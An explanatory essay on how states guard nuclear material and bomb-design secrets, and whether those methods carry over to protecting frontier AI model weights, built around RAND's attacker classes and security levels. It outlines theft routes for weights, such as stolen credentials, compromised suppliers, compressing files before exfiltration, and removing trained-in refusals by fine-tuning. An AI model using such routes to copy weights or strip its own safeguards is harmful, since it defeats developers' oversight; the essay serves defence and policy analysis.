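# How governments secure nuclear material, pathogens, cyber weapons and state secrets, and whether the same methods can protect AI model weights

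## What model weights are and who might steal them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. Training starts with more or less random values and adjusts them over weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips, until the model predicts text well and follows instructions. Anyone who then has the weights, enough suitable chips and a fairly short program to combine them can run the model without the training data or the people who built it.

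That makes the weights of the strongest models worth stealing, and many people who work on AI policy now think states may have to help guard them. Governments have decades of practice guarding other things whose loss could be catastrophic, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, bomb designs, lethal viruses and bacteria, software for breaking into foreign computers, and the names of spies. Each has its own security regime, with its own rules, costs and record of failure. How much a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability) can learn from those regimes depends first on what weights are.

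### A file that a computer must open to use

A model's weights are stored as a single file or a set of files. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, refers to "what amounts to a single computer file somewhere in the development lab". Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. RAND, the American research organisation whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gave the field most of its vocabulary, also put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected it to grow.

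Two terabytes of weights would take about four and a half hours to leave a data centre at a gigabit per second, and about six months at a megabit per second. An egress limit slows theft by capping how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about the idea. Some thought such caps an extremely useful defence that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would severely disrupt that work without stopping thieves. A thief inside the system can also shrink the file before sending it. Rounding each weight from sixteen bits to four cuts the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality. No one can memorise a trillion weights, but the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, contains far less information, and RAND notes that an engineer could leave the building with it memorised.

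Encryption only partly protects model weights. A developer can encrypt them in storage, but to run the model, the chips have to multiply by the true values, because ordinary arithmetic on encrypted values gives nonsense. Mathematicians have devised ways to compute directly on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for models of this size. So whenever a model answers a question, the chips running it hold a readable copy of its weights in memory, and a popular model runs on many chips at once.

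The best partial remedy is confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts data only inside a sealed-off area that even the machine's operators cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production use. It reduces the weights' exposure considerably, but their owner must then trust the chip and its maker.

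### What a thief gains

The obvious reason to steal a model's weights is to save the money and time needed to train it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief would pay only to run the model, which is much cheaper. RAND estimated that cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

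*Certified Safe* calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". That seems slightly too strong, because someone who trained the model could also train its successor, and a thief with only the file mostly could not. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), makes this distinction. A stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas stolen know-how helps a rival build successive generations of models, provided the rival has the chips and engineers to apply it. However, weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A thief also needs hardware to run the model. A hobbyist with two terabytes of weights and a gaming computer could do very little with them, while a state with its own data centres could use the model at once.

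Stealing the weights also frees the thief from the developer's restrictions. Filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and the power to ban customers all operate outside the model, so they don't come with the stolen file. Other restrictions come from training the model to refuse some requests, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that such safeguards are often in the weights themselves. The thief gets these safeguards with the weights but can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of chosen examples.

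Much of what researchers know about the risks of stolen weights comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Bengio and colleagues explain that users can strip the safeguards from these models fairly easily, and that nobody can recall the copies once they have spread. Theft of a closed model would cause the same problems, but worse, because closed models are more capable on average and a thief has no reputation, licence or customer base to protect.

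How much harm a theft adds depends on how soon open models would match the stolen one. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If open developers will match a stolen model within months, the thief gains its capabilities only those months early. The case for very strong security therefore depends heavily on what a model can do before open models catch up, and on whether open developers keep releasing their best work.

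### RAND's attackers and security levels

Before 2024, a company could promise "strong security" and outsiders could not tell what that meant. RAND set out to create a common scale. It interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials, senior staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats. It then listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Nearly all have precedents in real operations against other targets.

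RAND sorts the 38 into nine groups. Four concern ordinary digital break-ins:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- defeating the access control system itself
- going around it, for instance by finding a forgotten and less protected copy

The other five cover attacks specific to AI systems, covert access to data or isolated networks, physical entry, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate. The attacks range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device to a military takeover of the building. The list also includes distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs, although the attacker doesn't take the weight file.

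A real operation combines several of these steps. A thief might trick an employee into revealing a password, use it to reach a server, exploit a software flaw to gain wider permissions, and finish with exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a protected system. The first step can be simple. RAND reports that the breach of LastPass, a company that stores other people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

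What attackers can do depends on their resources, so RAND defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC) and matched each to a security level (SL). Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Class of attacker | Resources for a single operation | Level | One measure the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication for accounts |
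| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights stay on servers and never on local devices |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access | SL3 | Several people must authorise sensitive access to the weights |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | SL4 | Hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store |
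| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure | SL5 | Stored weights sit on a completely isolated network |

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it, by choice or under coercion. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not try to stop insiders, and RAND names them as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer with hundreds of engineers can therefore follow industry best practice across the board and still have no real defence against one disgruntled researcher.

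The isolated network at SL5 is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. RAND makes an exception for copies in production, because a model that answers customers over the internet has to be reachable from the internet. An air gap is also not a complete defence, since digital access to air-gapped networks is one of the 38 vectors. RAND therefore calls for redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

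A state might spend a billion dollars, the top row of the budget scale, on stealing a model if it cannot buy enough chips to train its own or needs one this year, even though that is several times what GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train. RAND adds that the true extra cost to a major intelligence service is much lower than any such total, because the service has already paid for its tools and reuses them across many targets. RAND also judges that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer that would probably survive one can hardly count on surviving a series.

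RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on details of SL3, but they disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states. The definitions reflect this doubt. SL1 to SL4 describe systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, while SL5 describes one that "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. It offered all five levels as guidance for security teams, with no test that a company could pass or fail. Companies and governments have since used the levels as if they were a standard, which makes SL5 in particular seem more definite than RAND's work supports.

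### What is known about thefts

In 2024 RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably a second. The clear case is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved researchers in early 2023 and which anyone could get within about a week. The arguable one is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. No one had to break in to get either model, because the company had already given copies to outsiders, one of whom apparently passed them on.

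Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

The nearest thing to a later case came in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to enter some customer accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of those accounts. Later that month, an intruder broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks development machines and reached more customer data. Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026) reports that a well-known,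 financially motivated criminal group carried out the first attack.

Fireworks has not explained what "incomplete models" means. One of its customers, the software company Notion, used it to serve open-weight models, so at least some of the weights on its machines were public. The attacks show that two of RAND's vectors, stolen credentials and a weak supplier, have been used against the AI industry, though neither attack amounts to the theft of a frontier developer's flagship model. At least the first attack came from someone in the middle of RAND's scale, well below the level of a state.

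No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, but that is weak evidence that none has happened, and there could have been several. RAND observes that most intrusions by the most advanced hacking groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that discovered a theft would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the thief would also want to keep it secret. However, a state that had obtained a leading model and used it widely would leave some signs, and none has come to light.

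### Five questions for comparing weights with other guarded things

Whether a security practice that works for uranium also works for a file depends mainly on five properties of the thing being protected. Each property gives us a question to ask about every security regime.

1. Can the item be copied without trace? Weights can. A copy is identical to the original, the original stays where it was, and copying costs almost nothing. Any trace has to come from the surrounding system, such as a log that records who read the file.

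2. Is a loss noticed? With weights nothing goes missing, so an inventory will not reveal a theft. The developer has to catch the act itself, through odd network traffic or an unexplained login, or else recognise its own model later in someone else's hands.

3. How long does the item stay dangerous? A stolen model never decays, and it will do in ten years whatever it could do on the first day. Its advantage over models that anyone can download may last less than a year. Security for weights thus has to hold for a fairly short time, though for a new model every few months.

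4. How many people must handle it? Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens; others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Much depends on what "handle" means. Researchers and customers need a model's answers, and only a few tasks require free reading of the whole file. If a developer lets staff reach the weights only through software that will not hand out copies, many people can work with a model that very few could steal.

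5. Who holds it, the state or private firms? Private firms hold nearly all frontier weights, often on machines in other companies' data centres. Such firms can hire guards and buy good software. They cannot compel a supplier to open its books or run a counter-espionage service, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, they lack the classified intelligence on attackers that governments have.

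## Nuclear weapons and material: guards, accounting and two-person control

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used in nuclear bombs, differ from model weights on nearly all five of these points. No one can copy a kilogram of plutonium, so a thief has to carry it out of the building, and the store then holds a kilogram less. Plutonium also stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, because half of any stock of plutonium-239, the form used in bombs, remains after 24,000 years. Relatively few people need to handle it. Governments own most of the bomb-grade stock and license the companies that hold the rest.

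Because the material behaves like this, a plant can do more than put guards round it. It can weigh its stock to find out whether any has gone, and it can keep a close watch on the few people who handle it. (Bomb designs are information that a thief can copy, and a separate body of law covers them.)

### Grading the material and describing the attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and writes security guidance for them, sorts material into three categories by how useful it would be to someone building a bomb. For uranium this depends on enrichment, meaning the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, and uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian sites, uses the same thresholds, and the NRC's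 *Appendix M to Part 110* sets them out for material that has not been in a reactor:

| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | More than 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 10 kg |
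| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out, and sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Category I, the level with the strictest protection, starts at a quarter of that amount for plutonium and a fifth for uranium. This leaves some margin against a thief who steals more than once.

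Grading directs spending to where a theft would matter most, so a university with a few grams of plutonium does not need a large armed guard force. Where targets of different grades share an area, the IAEA's technical guidance on physical protection recommends applying the stricter rules to the whole area. It also recommends balanced protection, so that a thief meets comparable obstacles by every route, since a thick vault door is little use if the wall beside it is thin.

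The protection a site needs also depends on who might attack it, since ten guards who could stop a burglar might not stop a trained squad with explosives. Governments therefore write a design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. It typically covers the number of attackers, their weapons and vehicles, and any help from insiders. Governments keep the details secret. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* gives states a step-by-step method for writing one, and it includes attacks on computers.

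A design basis threat also limits which attackers a plant's operator has to defend against, and the state is responsible for anything worse. US rules for power reactors explicitly exempt operators from designing their plants to withstand attack by an enemy of the United States.

Many nuclear sites plan for only one insider at a time, according to *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold bomb-usable material, no one rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. Yet insider conspiracies made up about a tenth of the crimes in one database the guide cites. In 1998, a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb.

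### Guards against the clock

Attackers can get through any barrier if they have enough time, so physical protection is a race between them and the guards. The rule is that the delay left after detection must exceed the time that guards need to respond. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military manual on electronic security systems, illustrates it with an intruder who has to do five things:

- climb the fence, which takes about 9 seconds
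- cross open ground, about 1 minute
- break through the building's outer door or wall, about 1 minute 30 seconds
- break through a hardened inner door, about 3 minutes
- finish the job inside, 3 minutes

The figures here are midpoints where the manual gives a range, with a minute for the open ground. The total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. Suppose the guards need 7 minutes to arrive in force. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm as the intruder starts to climb, they arrive with 1 minute 39 seconds to spare. If the fence sensor is broken and the alarm goes off only when the outer door gives way, the intruder has 6 minutes of work left and the guards arrive a minute late. According to the IAEA's guidance, only delay after the first detection helps the response, so the time the intruder spent getting past the fence and the outer door didn't help the guards.

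Detecting an intruder requires a sensor to raise an alarm and a person to confirm that the alarm is real. The IAEA's guidance on evaluating these systems therefore defines the probability of detection as the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment. If sensors pick up 95 per cent of intruders and guards properly check half of the alarms, the site detects 47.5 per cent of intruders.

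Something like this happened in 2012 at Y-12, the Tennessee complex where the US keeps much of its highly enriched uranium. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four layers of fences, setting off several sensors. They hammered and poured blood on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons, and it was some time before anyone came to look. Bunn and Sagan explain that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that would have shown guards what had set off an alarm had been broken for months. Armed guards inside the building heard the hammering but assumed it was construction work, although it was not yet dawn. The protesters were peaceful and had no means of getting inside, but they had got through the outer defences of one of the most heavily guarded buildings in the country with little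 more than bolt cutters.

A checklist might not have caught this, because the fences, sensors, cameras and guards were all there. The IAEA accepts checklists for lower-risk sites, but acknowledges in its guidance that they are better at showing compliance than effectiveness. Sites with Category I or II material need more frequent and deeper evaluation, including performance tests of their defences. The most demanding test is a force-on-force exercise, a full-scale mock assault on the site's own guards by people playing the attackers described in the design basis threat. NRC inspectors run these exercises at US nuclear power plants at least every three years.

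Mock attacks are useful only if they are run honestly. In January 2004 the Department of Energy's inspector general reported that Wackenhut, the company that guarded Y-12, had been cheating on its exercises there for years. Managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. They swapped in their best people and parked trucks where defenders could use them as cover. Several participants said that defenders had also disabled the sensors on their laser-tag gear so that no one could score a hit on them. Everyone involved had a reason to want good scores and little reason to care whether they were accurate. Until 2003 the force received "outstanding" ratings and a total of $2.2 million in bonuses.

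### Weighing the stock

Fences and mock attacks do little about an employee who takes a few grams at a time. For that, nuclear plants rely on material accounting, which means measuring stocks and flows to find out whether any material is missing. At the end of each period the plant calculates its "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The sum in brackets is the amount the plant should hold according to its records, and the closing stock is the amount its staff find. In a store of sealed, numbered items, such as fuel rods, the difference should be exactly zero. In a plant that dissolves, grinds or presses the material, the difference is almost never zero, even if everyone is honest, because powder sticks to equipment, some material goes out with the waste, and each measurement has an error. The IAEA's glossary lists the expected errors,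 as one standard deviation of the whole balance: 0.5 per cent for a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 1 per cent for one that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and 25 per cent for a separate store of waste.

If a fuel plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings, a measurement error of 0.5 per cent gives the material unaccounted for (MUF) a standard deviation of 4 kg. The operator has to decide how large the MUF must be to raise the alarm, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms. If a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is tolerable, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 6.6 kg.

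If a thief takes 6.6 kg, measurement error is as likely to lower the result as to raise it, so the alarm fails to sound half the time. For the alarm to sound 95 per cent of the time, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.29 × 4 kg, or about 13 kg. That is well over the 8 kg that might be enough for a bomb. A thief who took 8 kg would escape notice about a third of the time.

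The problem grows with the size of the plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant designed to extract plutonium from used fuel. With a 1 per cent error and one stocktaking a year, the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect there was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

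More frequent stocktaking helps, because less material passes through between counts. If the fuel plant in the example handled its 800 kg evenly over a year, took stock every month and kept the same percentage error, it could detect a loss of just over 1 kg in any month. But Lyman notes that a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week, because staff must clean out the equipment and measure what they find. Plants therefore estimate the material still in process, which brings back some of the error. They could also lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms, as Lyman thinks they should since the attacks of September 2001.

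But a false alarm can be very expensive. By 1994 a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, probably stuck inside its equipment. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure what was there. The operator refused until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, and then needed more than two years and $100 million to bring the figure below 10 kg.

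At Thorp, a British plant that extracted plutonium from used fuel, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building. The operator had advertised its accounting as close to real time, but accounting staff noticed the discrepancy about eight months after the leak began. They still noticed it before any safety instrument gave a clear warning. No one had stolen the plutonium in either case. Accounting finds large losses, but slowly, and it often takes months more to learn whether a loss is real.

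Someone who steals small amounts over a long period can stay within the margin of error in a plant's accounts. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, a trusted, long-serving employee, stole 1.5 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium from the Luch plant at Podolsk, near Moscow. He later told interviewers that he had taken it a little at a time over several months and stayed within the losses that the plant allowed for. No one at the plant noticed that it was missing. Police found it by luck when they stopped him at a railway station with neighbours whom they suspected of a different theft. The uranium contained about 1.35 kg of uranium-235, enough for Category II but only about a twentieth of a significant quantity. Bunn and Sagan regard insider theft of this kind as typical. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases no one realised that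 the material was missing, which also suggests an insider.

### Two people, screened people and coded locks

The oldest defence against insiders is two-person control, a rule that no one may reach or act on a protected item alone. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017) traces it to banks and others who guarded money, who used it long before nuclear weapons existed. The US Air Force marks out "no-lone zones" around its nuclear weapons. Everyone working on a weapon there must have passed a reliability check, know the task and be able to recognise an incorrect or unlawful act quickly. The last condition matters most, because a second person who cannot tell proper maintenance from sabotage offers little protection.

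Moon's *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* describes what American officials learned when they helped the Russian military protect its warheads in the 1990s and 2000s. The Russians had a three-person rule, stricter than two-person control, under which a supervisor watched two people work. They also put bulletproof glass between the crews who moved warheads by rail and the guards at the site to make it harder for the two groups to conspire, even though both had the same clearances.

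A known weakness of two-person control is that outsiders can threaten both people at once. In 1983 robbers entered a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where the two guards who could open the vault each knew only part of the combination. An employee working with the gang had identified them. The robbers poured flammable liquid over both men and left with about £26 million in gold and other valuables. In Belfast in 2004 a gang seized the homes of two Northern Bank officials, who held the vault keys between them, and stole £26.5 million. A court later acquitted one of the officials of involvement in the robbery. Requiring a second person makes betrayal by one employee much harder, but adds less protection against a gang willing to take hostages.

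Nuclear organisations therefore also assess the people themselves. The US Department of Energy runs the Human Reliability Program for staff who work on nuclear explosives, or who guard or have access to Category I material. Members need a high-level clearance and must requalify every year, with a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, and random drug and alcohol tests. The process may also include lie-detector tests. Colleagues must report behaviour that worries them, and a manager can take someone off the work immediately. The Department of Defense has a similar programme for people who handle its nuclear weapons.

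Moon found that the two countries used much the same equipment in different ways. The Americans tested people at random across the whole workforce, to deter misconduct and weed out those with long-term problems. The Russians tested people just before a mission, and were keen to know whether the Americans had a test for hangovers, which they did not. A Russian who failed might only miss that mission. Combining the methods would probably have worked better than either alone, but neither side was interested.

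Such programmes also depend on colleagues reporting their concerns. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, with unescorted access to all but their most sensitive areas. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to look out if a holy war came. None of them seems to have reported these remarks, though the rules required them to. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

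Coded locks protect the weapon even if all of this fails. The American version, the permissive action link, keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. Pedersen quotes a 1962 memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, which lists dangers the locks should address, including a single "individual psychotic", unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and seizure by an organised group or a foreign power. The locks had two-person control built in. When soldiers changed the code on some early models, one man set the first half and another the second, so neither knew the whole. As late as 1987 the navy's submarine missiles had no such locks, because a launch already needed the cooperation of so many of the crew. A coded lock cannot prevent theft, but it keeps a thief from using a stolen bomb immediately. A thief with enough time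 and skill might still cut out the plutonium.

Despite these layers, the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for about a day and a half in August 2007. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota intended to load a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles carrying dummy warheads, but six had real ones. The people who took the missiles out of storage, towed them and loaded them all failed to make the checks that would have revealed the difference, and a member of the aircrew looked only at the side with the dummies. The bomber stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Louisiana, and stood there for hours more before anyone noticed the real warheads or realized that they were missing from Minot.

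Warheads are numbered items, so the accounting should have been exact, but it failed because no one looked. Two-person control also failed because the trained and certified people who worked in teams at every stage shared the same wrong assumption. A second person is a good check on bad intentions but a weaker one on a mistake the whole team shares.

Guards can themselves be a threat. Bunn and Sagan cite a RAND database of crimes from 1990 in which guards committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts at guarded sites. Those sites were not nuclear, so the figure is not an exact measure of the risk to plutonium, but a senior Russian nuclear security manager also called guards "the most dangerous internal adversaries". Guards know where the cameras point and how long the patrols take, so hiring more of them may add risk as well as protection.

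### Applying nuclear practice to weights

Graded categories carry over to model weights fairly easily. A frontier developer holds small models, old models and its latest flagship, and has no reason to guard them all equally. Plutonium can be graded by mass because the physics of a bomb determines how much is dangerous, and that amount hardly changes. File size doesn't measure a model's danger in the same way, so its grade would have to come from tests of what it can do, such as helping someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. The grade should fall once anyone can download an equally capable model.

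Model weights also differ from nuclear material because a nuclear site can drop to a lower security category by keeping less material, while every complete copy of a model's weights is as dangerous as the first. Backups and the copies that serve customers all need the highest level of protection, because a thief will target the least protected one.

The idea of an official description of the attacker also applies to AI model weights, and RAND's five classes of attacker come close to one. However, RAND's levels are advice, while a government can base a design basis threat on secret intelligence, require sites to defend against it and send inspectors to check. A harder problem is that US reactor owners need not prepare for attack by an enemy state, whereas foreign states are the thieves that frontier developers have most reason to fear. Under an exact copy of the nuclear arrangement, companies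 would be responsible for stopping criminals and perhaps lesser spies, and someone else would have to deal with the top two classes.

Mock attacks may work even better for model weights than for uranium. A mock gun battle needs safety rules and laser-tag gear, and the guards usually know it is coming. Hired hackers can use real tools against the real network for weeks without warning the defenders, and try to steal a dummy file as large as the model. The Y-12 scandal is a reason to keep the testers independent of the people whose bonuses depend on the result. Even in an honest exercise, a developer that defeats its testers has only shown that it can stop attackers of about their ability, and no company can hire the equivalent of a thousand specialists with a billion dollars.

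A developer protecting model weights must also delay a thief long enough to respond, but the theft can happen much faster. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second, which is ordinary inside a data centre, can move a two-terabyte model in under three minutes. A person would have little time to react to an alarm, so a machine has to cut the connection. The developer also can't rely on recovering the weights afterwards. Police recovered Smirnov's uranium at a railway station, but a developer that traced a stolen file could never be sure that it had found every copy.

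Two-person control is probably the most useful method for developers to borrow. Software can enforce it more strictly than a sign on a door, by refusing to release the weights until a second person approves. Cryptographers can also split a decryption key into several parts so that no one can use it alone, much as soldiers split the codes for early weapon locks. The Air Force's conditions matter here too, because an engineer who approves forty requests a day without reading them offers no more protection than the crews at Minot. The rule also has to cover the people who run the access system, who do the job of guards in a data centre. A systems administrator such as Edward Snowden, who copied secret files from the US National Security Agency, can often get round controls that bind everyone else.

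AI companies can adopt only part of a nuclear reliability programme. The best evidence for them that such programmes help comes from a study of insider sabotage of computer systems in critical infrastructure. It found that 97 per cent of the attackers had already worried supervisors or colleagues, and 92 per cent of the cases followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. A company can act on such warning signs without government help, by taking complaints seriously and promptly withdrawing access when someone leaves on bad terms. Other parts of the programme are harder to copy, because US law bars most private employers from requiring lie-detector tests, and researchers who dislike random drug tests can go to a competitor. Such checks are more realistic for a few dozen people with direct access to the weights than for a whole research staff.

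Material accounting does not work for model weights. If a developer starts the month with one copy of its model, receives none, sends none out and finishes with one copy, the material unaccounted for is zero, even if someone copied the file every night. A register of authorised copies is still worthwhile, because a forgotten copy is an easy target, but it will never include a thief's copy. The nearest substitute for accounting is to measure what leaves the building instead of what remains in it, as egress limits do. This brings back a version of the problem at Luch, because a busy model sends out a lot of legitimate data every day and a patient thief could try to hide a small, steady leak in it.

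Encryption is the equivalent of a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, and for stored weights it arguably works better. Someone who steals a locked bomb has its plutonium, while a well-encrypted file is useless to a thief without the key. But a nuclear weapon can stay locked for its whole life, whereas a developer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it. Encryption can therefore protect backups, copies in transit and trained models that are not yet in use. When a model is in daily use, its weights are safe only if the machines running it, and the people who control those machines, keep thieves out.

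## Nuclear design secrets: information that is classified from the start

A bomb design is much more like a model's weights than plutonium is, because a thief can copy it without removing the original. The United States therefore protects its nuclear designs mainly through an unusual law that makes the information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone with no connection to the government. Some people now propose a similar rule for AI research.

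### Secret without anyone deciding so

Most government secrets are created when an official judges that releasing information would harm national security and marks it as classified. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), officials can do this only if the government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.

Nuclear information is classified without an official having to decide that it should be. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium and plutonium that fuel them, and on using those materials to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it and is still in force, explicitly added weapon design but otherwise changed the definition little. Quist notes in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy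 Act* that officials can remove information from this category but cannot add to it. Anything that fits the definition belongs to the category from the start, or is "born classified".

Congress made the category so wide partly because legislators found it too hard to separate basic science from the related technology. Senator McMahon's first draft of the 1946 Act would have restricted only the technology and left the science free. News of Soviet atomic spying in the United States and Canada broke during the debate, and the final version covered nearly everything. By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, so it loosened the test for release. Officials could now declassify data if publishing it carried no "undue risk", whereas before they had to find that it would not harm national security.

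The definition applies no matter who owns the information, so it binds private inventors. If a citizen sketched a new bomb design, the government could in theory claim the sketch. The inventor breaks no law by having the idea, but may not share it with anyone without authorisation and, as Quist notes, could lose the right to keep it for lack of a security clearance. People who communicate Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, face fines and prison. The rule is this broad because a new discovery might be too dangerous to leave uncontrolled while an official decides whether to classify it.

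Energy Department regulations have softened this a little since 1998. Only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can now classify privately produced information. They must do so personally and in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly. This rule fits awkwardly with the Act, because information that is born classified shouldn't need anyone to classify it.

### Access permits and the SILEX process

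The 1954 Act encouraged a civilian nuclear industry but included no procedure for giving companies the secrets they needed. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, introduced access permits, which let a company use Restricted Data in its business. Under the current rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a permit normally lasts two years. Employees still need their own clearances, and the company gives up any claim to compensation if the government makes its resulting inventions secret.

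The terms are much harsher for companies that work on enriching uranium by centrifuge or gaseous diffusion, even if they want none of the government's data. Such a company must:

- send the Energy Department technical reports every quarter
- open its equipment and data to the department's inspectors at all reasonable times
- license its patents and trade secrets, for reasonable royalties, to the government and to other firms at the department's request
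- keep even its own staff's discoveries from anyone the department has not approved

The department can refuse or revoke a permit on grounds of national defence. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies that had held permits for centrifuge research to stop the work, and all four did.

SILEX, a way of enriching uranium with lasers, is the closest precedent for a frontier developer whose own product becomes a state secret. Two scientists at the Australian company Silex Systems invented it in Sydney in the 1990s, and in 1996 an American enrichment company, USEC, bought rights to develop it. A cheaper way to make reactor fuel might also produce bomb material more cheaply. In June 2001 the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001) made parts of the process Restricted Data.

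This was the first use of the 1998 procedure, but the government had treated private inventions as secret before. Secrecy News later reported that officials remembered at least two other cases, including laser fusion work at the company KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Commission had also told "any person" who demonstrated a new way of separating isotopes to report it and wait for instructions.

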